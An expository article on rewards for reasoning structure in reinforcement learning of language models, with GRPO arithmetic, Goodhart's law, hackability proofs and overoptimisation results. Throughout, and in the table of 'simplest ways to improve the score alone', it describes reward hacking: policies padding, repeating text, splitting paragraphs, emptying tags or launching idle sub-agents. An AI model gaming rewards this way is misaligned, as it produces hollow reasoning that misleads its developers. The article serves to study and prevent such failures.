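# Proxy rewards for reasoning structure in reinforcement learning, and how policies learn to game them

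## What a reward for reasoning structure is

Language models that solve mathematics or programming problems usually write out their working before they answer. Developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. A reward for reasoning structure is a part of that score that depends on the form of the working, such as its length, the number of paragraphs, how often the word "wait" occurs, whether certain tags enclose it, or how many parallel branches it opens. Designers usually care about something else, such as careful thought, low running cost or readability. They reward form because a few lines of code can measure it, and nobody has a comparable program for careful thought. A model in training can therefore raise this part of its score without improving the quality the designers want.

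### The training loop

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The reasoning the policy writes before its answer is called the *chain of thought*.

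For many problems, a program can check the final answer against a key or run the submitted code on tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes these checkers as fixed rules that return a pass, a fail or a number without a human judge. The *outcome reward* is the part of the reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the chain of thought.

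*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one large run, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored all 512 answers. The update then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their question and lowered the probability of those that scored below it. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

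The algorithm behind this run is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the policy has written n answers to one question, with rewards R₁ to Rₙ. The *advantage* of answer i is the number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes that answer's probability:

**Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)**

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

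With an outcome reward, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a pointless digression in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem. Advantages also depend only on how rewards differ within a group of answers to the same question. When all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens most on questions that are much too easy or much too hard.

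### Adding a term for structure

Most of the rewards at issue have the form

**R = R_correct + β · S**

where R_correct is the outcome reward, S is a score computed from the form of the reasoning, and β is a weight. S can be negative, in which case it acts as a penalty. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, for example, gave 1 for a correct answer, set β to 0.01, and subtracted a point in S for every paragraph beyond the fewest that any correct answer in the group had needed.

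*Reward shaping* is the practice of adding reward terms to guide learning. A *proxy reward* is a reward for a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and a *structural proxy* is a proxy reward computed from the form of the reasoning. Many structural proxies need a program to first split the text into *segments*, which are paragraphs, sentences or tagged blocks. A *step* is a distinct logical move. Programs can find segments easily but can hardly find steps at all. Liu and colleagues list defining a step as an open difficulty even for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning.

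One motive for the extra term is that the outcome reward is sparse. It is given only once, at the end of a text that may be thousands of tokens long, and it can't distinguish between two failed attempts of very different merit. It also can't distinguish sound reasoning from shallow pattern matching that happens to reach the right number, as Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) argue in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. Their own baseline reward for a 3-billion-parameter model gave 3 points for an exactly right answer to a school arithmetic problem and 5 for correct use of four tags. A correctly tagged wrong answer lost 1.5 points for the error but still scored 3.5 out of a possible 8. Under GRPO, the format points matter mostly early in training, because they cancel out when every answer in the group receives them.

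Another motive is to encourage deeper reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose, although it was not rewarded for length, and *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) starts from the premise that longer responses are associated with a larger search space. It was therefore natural to try rewarding length directly to see whether reasoning ability improved.

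Many designers instead reward brevity, because each token takes computing time. Wu and colleagues cite reasoning models that use thousands of tokens to answer "What is 2+3?", and the 7-billion-parameter model they started from averaged 14,839 tokens per AIME problem.

Some reward terms are meant to make a model's output easier to read or parse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, so Guo and colleagues trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an added reward equal to the share of words in the target language. They kept this reward even though it slightly lowered performance, because people found the result easier to read. They also rewarded both models for enclosing their reasoning in tags, so that a person or a program could separate it from the answer.

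The most recent motive is speed. If a problem splits into independent parts, several branches of reasoning can run at once. *Parason* (2026) describes a reward that puts correctness first, then adds bonuses for parallel branches and a capped bonus for shortening the critical path, the longest chain of tokens the model must write one after another. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead rewards a team of research agents only for the final outcome, and measures the speed-up from working in parallel without rewarding it.

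### One problem, two solutions

The counts behind these rewards can differ even for very simple reasoning, such as working out what two adults and three children pay at a museum that charges 7 pounds for an adult and 4 pounds for a child.

**Solution A**

> Branch 1: two adults pay 2 × 7 = 14. Branch 2: three children pay 3 × 4 = 12. Together they pay 14 + 12 = 26. Counted another way, five people at the child price pay 5 × 4 = 20, and the two adults owe 3 more each, which gives 26 again.

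**Solution B**

> Step 1: There are two adults.
>
> Step 2: They pay 2 × 7 = 14.
>
> Step 3: Wait, there are children too.
>
> Step 4: They pay 3 × 4 = 12.
>
> Step 5: Wait, now add. 14 + 12 = 26.

In the table, each word, number and arithmetic sign counts as one token; a real tokeniser would give somewhat different totals.

| Measure | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 55 | 41 |
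| Paragraphs | 1 | 5 |
| Uses of "wait" | 0 | 2 |
| Step tags | 0 | 5 |
| Branches | 2 | 0 |
| Steps, counted by hand | 5 | 3 |

Solution A contains more reasoning than Solution B, including a check by a different route, but a paragraph counter gives it the lowest possible score. A keyword counter would miss that check because it uses none of the keywords, but would count the two uses of "wait" in Solution B, although Solution B never goes back over anything.

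Suppose these two answers form a GRPO group, with S equal to the number of paragraphs and β = 0.01. Both are correct, so the rewards are 1.01 and 1.05. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are −1 for Solution A and +1 for Solution B. Training therefore makes the thinner solution more likely. A smaller β would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Whenever all the answers in a group are correct, the structural term alone determines which ones the update favours. If S counted tokens instead, the signs would be reversed.

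The counts do somewhat better on real output than in this invented pair. Wu and colleagues took 2,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, had Google's Gemini 2.5 count the steps in each, and found a correlation of 0.661 between the number of steps and the number of paragraphs. The square of that correlation is about 0.44, so paragraph counts account for less than half of the variation in step counts. The true link may be weaker, because the instruction to Gemini explained how the paragraphs were separated and asked it to count even short ones.

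Similarly, running more branches at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models that divide a task among several sub-agents, which are further copies of a model. Kimi-k2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini-3-flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

### The proxies and how to raise them

Each row below pairs a count with the quality it represents and with the cheapest way to improve the score and nothing else.

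| What the reward counts | What it stands for | Simplest way to improve the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | Depth of thought | Repeat a passage |
| Fewer tokens | Thrift | Leave out the reasoning and write only the answer |
| More paragraphs or sentences | More steps | Break the same text into smaller pieces |
| Fewer paragraphs | No redundant steps | Merge several steps into one paragraph |
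| Words such as "wait" or "alternatively" | Reflection, trying other approaches | Insert the word and carry on as before |
| Tags | Readable, separable reasoning | Write the tags with little or nothing between them |
| Parallel branches or sub-agents | Good decomposition, speed | Open branches that do no useful work |

Several of these exploits have appeared in training. Wu and colleagues' policy first dropped redundant paragraphs, as intended, but later packed separate steps into single long paragraphs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls it "pseudo-parallelism" when a coordinating model launches idle sub-agents to collect a bonus. Combining proxies does not obviously help, because every added term gives the policy something else to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes.

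### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, or gaming, means obtaining more proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or harms it. Either term can apply without the model intending to do this. People in other fields call the same pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Researchers can sometimes measure reward hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses an arithmetic task in which a model can tamper with its own evaluation, and defines reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a second reward. For structural proxies, this second reward is usually unavailable. Researchers often have to use accuracy instead, which can hold steady while the reasoning gets emptier. A rise in a rewarded count can therefore reflect either better reasoning or gaming of the proxy.

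A measure of reasoning structure can rise without the reasoning getting better. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a reward that punished short wrong answers more than long ones. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Over the same period, it used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers had treated as a rough sign that it was trying another approach.

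Tags can lose their content in the same way. One experiment in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a Qwen3 model for the right format and the right answer. Late in training, the output shrank to 9 tokens, just enough to satisfy both criteria, and the reward climbed back to about its earlier level. The short outputs gave answers but no reasons to inspect, so whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the goal was to get reasons as well as answers.

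**The count rises and accuracy falls.** With the length reward in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, responses grew, more of them hit the maximum length before reaching an answer, and accuracy dropped. This is the easiest outcome to notice, since anyone who tracks accuracy will see it.

**The count rises together with the quality.** DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example. Its responses lengthened and its use of "wait" jumped while its results improved. The reward did not count either one, so the policy could not raise its reward just by producing more of them. However, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and length and performance both jumped, so some of the joint rise reflects the higher limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also far larger than the models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that supply most of the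 evidence on structural rewards, and a pattern that arose in it without being rewarded may not hold in a small model that is rewarded for showing it.

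## Why optimisation breaks the link between the count and the quality

Answers with more paragraphs tend to contain more steps, but training on the paragraph count weakens that link. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind this collapse. Each involves a goal, which the designer cannot observe directly, and a metric that stands in for it. In the examples below, the goal is the number of steps in an answer and the metric is the number of paragraphs.

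### Four ways the link can fail

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. The number of paragraphs depends on formatting as well as the number of steps, since some answers start a new line after every sentence and others run several steps together. Picking the answers with the most paragraphs therefore selects for choppy formatting as well as for steps. Suppose that answers contain 10 steps on average, with a variance of 4, and that formatting changes the number of paragraphs by an amount with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. If both are normally distributed, an answer with 16 paragraphs contains 13 steps on average, because half of the excess over 10 comes from formatting. The correlation of 0.661 that Wu and colleagues measured would imply slightly more noise than this. The expected number of steps still rises with the number of paragraphs, so this kind of noise makes the gain in steps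 smaller than the paragraph count suggests but does not make the proxy harmful.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the metric outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to quality. Among answers of 5 to 40 paragraphs, those with more paragraphs may well contain more steps. At 400 paragraphs, each one might hold a single phrase or repeat an earlier one, and the answer might hit its maximum length before reaching a conclusion. The paragraph counter would still count correctly, but the designer's assumption that the count tracks the steps would fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem for learned reward models, which have to score text that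 becomes less like their training data as the policy changes.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric directly. Paragraphs and steps go together in ordinary text because starting a new step is a reason to start a new paragraph, but inserting a line break does not create a step. Manheim and Garrabrant call such direct changes metric manipulation and compare them to a teacher raising test scores without teaching anything.

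*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent that responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and that some people then bred cobras to collect the reward. In their model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that hardly varied before the incentive existed, and changes it. The habit of breaking lines could be such a cause once paragraphs earn a bonus. Whether a language model counts as an agent in this sense depends partly on the definition. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply the label only to a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and they thought the models of the time were too weak to do this. A policy can game a paragraph bonus without that ability, because line breaks vary by chance between sampled answers and each update reinforces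 the answers that happen to have more of them.

One training run can pass through several of these mechanisms. The first update only selects among answers that the policy already writes, so the main problem is noise. Later updates build on earlier ones and move the count out of its ordinary range. The policy can easily keep raising the count by adding line breaks, which require no extra reasoning.

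### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy could be safe to optimise. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J_true(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

**J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)**

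A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. A structural count can easily be hackable. In the museum problem, a policy that always writes Solution B produces more paragraphs but fewer steps than one that always writes Solution A, so a reward for paragraphs is hackable if the true reward is the number of steps.

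Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A simplified version of the argument starts from a policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, which any non-trivial unhackable pair must have. Both rewards can be rescaled so that these two policies score 1 and 0. If a third policy scores 0.8 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward, it can be compared with a mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst policy 40% of the time, and so scores 0.6 on both. Moving from the mixture to the third policy raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0.4, so the pair is hackable. A non-trivial pair can avoid this only if every policy has the same rescaled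 score on both rewards. Language models can in principle produce such mixtures, because each next-token probability can depend on all the text so far.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The result still holds for the set of policies that come close to the highest proxy reward and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. A policy in either set stays in it after any small enough change to its probabilities. The set of policies within a small distance of a reference model has the same property, so limiting drift from that model cannot make a proxy unhackable, although it can reduce the damage.

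Skalse and colleagues proved that finite sets of policies do allow non-trivial unhackable proxies that don't simply copy the true ranking. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reduces the set to two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the current proxy, so only one comparison matters. A developer choosing among a dozen saved versions of a model also faces a finite set, but still needs some measure of quality to know whether the proxy ranks them correctly.

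A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also counts pairs in which training would never find the better policy, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose hand-built proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for paragraph counts or length targets, but it doesn't establish how far a given proxy can be optimised before hacking begins.

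### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 generation. To avoid having people judge a very large number of answers, they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave the policy.

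To measure how far the policy had moved, they used KL divergence, which quantifies how differently two policies distribute probability over their outputs. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose gold score is set at 0. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

**R = d (a − b · log d)**

where a and b are fitted constants. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

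**R = d (a − b · d)**

Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve falls back to zero, the initial policy's level, at twice the distance of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

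"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone could not have caused it. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy.

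These exact curves may not carry over to structural rewards. Gao and colleagues used general instructions, not reasoning problems, and their proxies were learned models. Their most encouraging result, that proxies became more robust with more parameters and more labels, also does not apply to a paragraph counter.

Liu and colleagues later reported that process reward models may be severely hacked during reinforcement learning, and that rewards for the final outcome can work better. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy hold and then fall when the reward used a hand-written count. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with a bonus for short correct answers, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In one run, the average output halved from 5,553 to 2,778 tokens over the first 400 steps, while accuracy fell only from 88.8%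 to 87.8%. By step 1,000, the average was 984 tokens and accuracy was 55.8%. A second run with a different random seed still had 84.4% accuracy after 1,200 steps, so the point at which quality falls can vary a lot even with the same model and reward.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether keeping a policy close to its starting point is enough to prevent such a fall. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. The answer depends on how often the initial policy produces outputs with extreme errors. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In that case, a policy can produce outputs with an error above a large threshold t about c/t of the time, for some constant c. This adds roughly c to its average reward however large t is, while the KL divergence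 from the initial policy shrinks towards zero as t grows. Because c can be as large as one likes, the average proxy reward can be too, even though the policy has barely moved and the utility has not improved. If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty instead raises the utility without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which quality falls as the proxy score rises among the highest-scoring outputs. This happens when the proxy's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality.

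Heavy tails probably don't explain the failures seen so far. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them consistent with light tails. Their theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the initial one, but not that training finds them. Their reassuring result for light-tailed error assumes that the error and the utility are independent, which does not seem to be true in practice.

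The distinction still matters when choosing a structural proxy. A check for tags that returns 0 or 1 is bounded, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. An uncapped paragraph count is limited only by the maximum length of an answer, which might allow thousands of paragraphs where an ordinary answer has thirty. GRPO partly limits the effect of such extremes, because in a group of 16 answers no advantage can exceed the square root of 15, about 3.9, however high the count.

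### What group normalisation does to a structural term

The same division by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences. In the museum example it cancelled β, and the same happens in any group of correct answers. If answer i has the structural score sᵢ, its reward is Rᵢ = 1 + β · sᵢ. The mean reward is 1 + β · mean(s), and the standard deviation is β · std(s). The advantage is then

**Aᵢ = β · (sᵢ − mean(s)) / (β · std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)**

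and β has cancelled.

Suppose a brevity reward sets s to minus the number of tokens, and four correct answers have 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens. The mean length is 1,015 tokens and the standard deviation is about 11.2, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether β is 0.3 or 0.000001. The size of the length differences also cancels, so answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would give the same four advantages. Training therefore discourages the longest answer as strongly when it is 3% longer than the shortest as when it is four times as long.

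The same thing happens when every answer is wrong, if wrong answers also receive the structural term. Their rewards are β · sᵢ, and four wrong answers with the same lengths as before get the same advantages. Training makes the wrong answer of 1,000 tokens more likely, although it is no better than the others. A reward for length would reinforce the wrong answer of 1,030 tokens instead. If only correct answers receive the structural term, an all-wrong group has no effect.

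In mixed groups, β does matter, because the gap between right and wrong answers contributes to the standard deviation. The table shows, for a group of 16, how much an answer's advantage changes when its structural score s rises by one standard deviation. It assumes that s has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to correctness, and that right and wrong answers both receive the term.

| Correct answers out of 16 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.3 |
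|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0 or 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a small β, the structural term hardly matters until every answer in the group is correct, when its influence jumps about 24-fold, while a large β distorts learning earlier. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 answers are right, correct answers of above-average length can receive negative advantages. Under the assumptions of the table, with β = 0.3, a correct answer receives a negative advantage if it scores more than about 0.2 standard deviations below the group's average on s. With β = 0.01, it would have to score more than 6 standard deviations below, which is impossible in a group of 16.

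In practice, the cancellation is approximate because implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.0001 and the brevity reward measures length in thousands of tokens, the shortest of the four answers above has an advantage of 1.30 with β = 0.3 but only 0.71 with β = 0.01. The constant matters most when β is tiny or the answers are nearly identical in length.

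Some variants of GRPO behave differently. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose it for training with a length penalty in *APR*. Other variants subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so a small β gives a small advantage even in uniform groups. That advantage may affect training more than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimiser, is insensitive to the overall scale of the training loss. If nearly every group is uniform, the structural term supplies most of the remaining signal, and Adam can scale it back up.

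Lee and colleagues give a different account of how normalisation causes collapse, centred on wrong answers. They kept the brevity bonus for correct answers at a weight of 0.3 and added a length term for wrong answers with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three runs collapsed, and accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 65.8% with the smallest weight. They argue that advantages diverge when all the answers in a group are wrong and have nearly the same length. But their own calculation for two wrong answers gives an advantage of magnitude exactly 1, however small the difference in length. Their stated training formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while they assume the opposite in their analysis. One of the two runs without any term for wrong answers also collapsed.

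Groups in which every answer was correct may be a better explanation. The model started at nearly 89% on MATH-500, so these groups were probably common in all five runs. In each such group, the bonus favoured shorter answers at full strength. Counting these groups during training would test this explanation.

### When the pressure should be greatest

The share of uniform groups depends on how often the policy answers a question correctly. If each of 16 answers independently has a 0.7 probability of being correct, only about 0.3% of groups are entirely correct. That share rises to 19% at a probability of 0.9, 44% at 0.95 and 85% at 0.99. Entirely wrong groups likewise become more common as the probability falls towards zero. Standard GRPO should therefore optimise the structural proxy more strongly as accuracy approaches either 0 or 1.

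If only correct answers receive the structural term, gaming should appear first on easy questions and get worse as the policy improves. If wrong answers receive it too, gaming should also appear on questions that the policy almost never solves. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, the reward favoured long wrong answers over short ones, and the model came to repeat itself on hard questions, which fits the second prediction. The nine-token outputs in the experiment on forecasting research success appeared late in training, which fits the first prediction, but the timing is weak evidence because many other things change during training.

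The theory also predicts that lowering β will do less than a designer might expect, since it weakens the proxy mainly in mixed groups.

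## Rewards for longer reasoning and for words of reflection

In early 2025, researchers had several reasons to reward models for writing more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers had lengthened as it improved, and models also seemed to learn more from imitating long reasoning than short reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate other models' solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 passed 70% when it was trained on long solutions that backtracked and corrected errors, and was still rising after 3.5 billion training tokens. Accuracy levelled off below 55% with short solutions. However, the long and short solutions came from different teacher models, so length was not the only difference.

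Some researchers also worried that an outcome reward alone would make reasoning shorter. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on 500 competition problems. Its correct answers averaged 3,295 tokens and its wrong ones averaged 14,442. A policy rewarded for correct answers might learn that short answers score better. Hard problems tend to produce both long answers and mistakes, so the gap doesn't show that short reasoning works better.

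A third motive was to keep the length of reasoning under control. *Demystifying* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and both models' reasoning grew until it overran a context window of about 16,000 tokens. Many answers then broke off before reaching a conclusion, and training accuracy at times dropped to near zero.

### The cosine reward

To steady this growth, the researchers wanted a reward that obeyed three rules. Correct answers should earn more than wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones should earn more, to save computing time. Among wrong answers, longer ones should lose less, so that the model would keep thinking when it was unlikely to be right. They used a cosine curve because it is smooth and easy to tune. For an answer of length L and a maximum length L_max, the reward is

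**R(L) = r₁ + ½ (r₀ − r₁)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))**

where r₀ is the reward at length zero and r₁ is the reward approached at the maximum length. (The paper's notation, taken literally, swaps these two values and contradicts its own definitions.) Correct and wrong answers have separate values of r₀ and r₁. In the main runs, the reward fell from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rose from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. An answer that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens got −10.

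| Length as a share of the maximum | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Limit reached | −10.00 | −10.00 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, this reward made length and training accuracy more stable than the plain reward did, and the trained model scored better on the test sets. With this reward, the model also began to repeat itself on hard questions.

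The table suggests why. Suppose the policy stretches an answer from a quarter of the maximum length to three quarters by repeating itself, without changing its conclusion. The reward drops by 0.71 if the answer is correct and rises by 7.07 if it is wrong. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever the answer has less than about a 91% chance of being correct. The expected gain is 3.2 at a 50% chance and 6.3 at a 10% chance.

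This also explains why, when training accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up harder, repetition increased, and the researchers needed a stronger repetition penalty. A policy with low accuracy seldom earns the reward for a correct answer, but it can nearly always reduce the penalty for a wrong one by writing more.

The reward's end values also affect reasoning length. When the reward for a correct answer rose with length, from 0 to 10, reasoning became far longer and the model became less able to finish within the context window. Length also grew more when correct answers earned less relative to the penalty for wrong ones, which the researchers interpret as learned risk aversion. If a very short answer earns 2 when correct and −10 when wrong, its expected reward is positive only if its chance of being correct exceeds 83%. If a correct answer earns 10 instead, the threshold is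 50%.

### A penalty for repeated text

The researchers' fix was an *N-gram penalty*, where an N-gram is a run of N consecutive tokens. A program checks every run of 40 tokens in the answer, and if one exactly matches an earlier run, each token in the repeat receives a penalty of −0.05. A token receives this penalty only once, even if it falls in several overlapping matches, so copying a 400-token passage once adds a total penalty of −20.

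For a wrong answer, each extra token raises the cosine reward by at most about 0.0011, so the penalty for a repeated token is roughly 45 times the most that token can add. With the penalty, the model scored better on the test sets and wrote shorter reasoning. However, the penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model can avoid it by changing one token in every 40 or by restating the same idea in new words.

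The penalty also worked better when applied to specific tokens than when it lowered the score of the whole answer. The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates advantages with a second, learned model instead of comparing answers within a group. PPO multiplies a reward that arrives k tokens later by γᵏ, where γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 1, a penalty at the end of an answer counts fully against every token before it, including sound reasoning. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens away has 37% of its weight, and one 500 tokens away has less than 1%. The researchers therefore changed PPO to give each type of reward its own discount factor.

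With the discount factor for correctness fixed at 1, lowering the repetition factor from 1 to 0.999 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.0% and also helped on two of the other three test sets. With a repetition factor of 0.99, the model beat the undiscounted version only on MATH-500, so the benefit was small and depended on the setting. Discounting correctness clearly hurt accuracy. With both factors at 0.99, the model scored 47.9% on MATH-500, below its 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

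These runs also show that a keyword count alone is a poor measure of reasoning, since the count fell in one case of worse reasoning and rose in another. The word "alternatively" became rarer as the model turned to repetition. It became more common when the researchers discounted correctness more heavily, and the model abandoned approaches too quickly to finish them.

### Paying for every token

The cosine reward pays only wrong answers for length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* describes a simpler reward that pays correct ones as well:

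**R = L / L_max + C**

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length term can't exceed 1, so a correct answer always scores at least as well as a wrong one. That protection has no effect when every answer to a question is wrong.

Suppose L_max is 16,000 and a GRPO group contains four wrong answers of 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 14,000 tokens. Their rewards are −0.75, −0.625, −0.5 and −0.125. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.23, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. These advantages depend only on length, so the update strongly reinforces the 14,000-token answer even if its last 8,000 tokens repeat one paragraph.

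Under this formula, the policy also does best by never finishing its answer to a question it can't solve. An answer that reaches the length limit earns the full length bonus of 1, so if it counts as wrong, its total reward is 0, while every finished wrong answer gets less than 0. The cosine reward avoids this by giving −10 to any answer that reaches the limit.

This fits the training run, in which the share of completed answers fell along with accuracy. The length reward increased length more than the researchers' other methods did, including three that encouraged length without adding a length term to the reward:

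- training only on questions whose correct answers were longer, on average, than the wrong ones
- training on the longest correct and shortest wrong answer when the correct one was longer
- leaving answers that hit the limit out of training

All three rewards increased length and lowered accuracy. The researchers concluded that longer responses are a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because part of the loss came from answers that were cut off at the length limit. It doesn't establish how the same policies would have done with a larger limit.

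### Length that grows without a length reward

Reasoning can also lengthen because of the way the training algorithm averages over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such effect to the GRPO loss. The loss divides each answer's contribution by its length. Apart from factors shared by the whole group, the weight on each token of answer i is

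**Aᵢ / Lᵢ**

In the earlier group, 4 of 16 answers are correct, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The weight per token is −0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 in one of 10,000 tokens, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as much. Among correct answers, tokens in shorter answers get a larger positive weight. The policy therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

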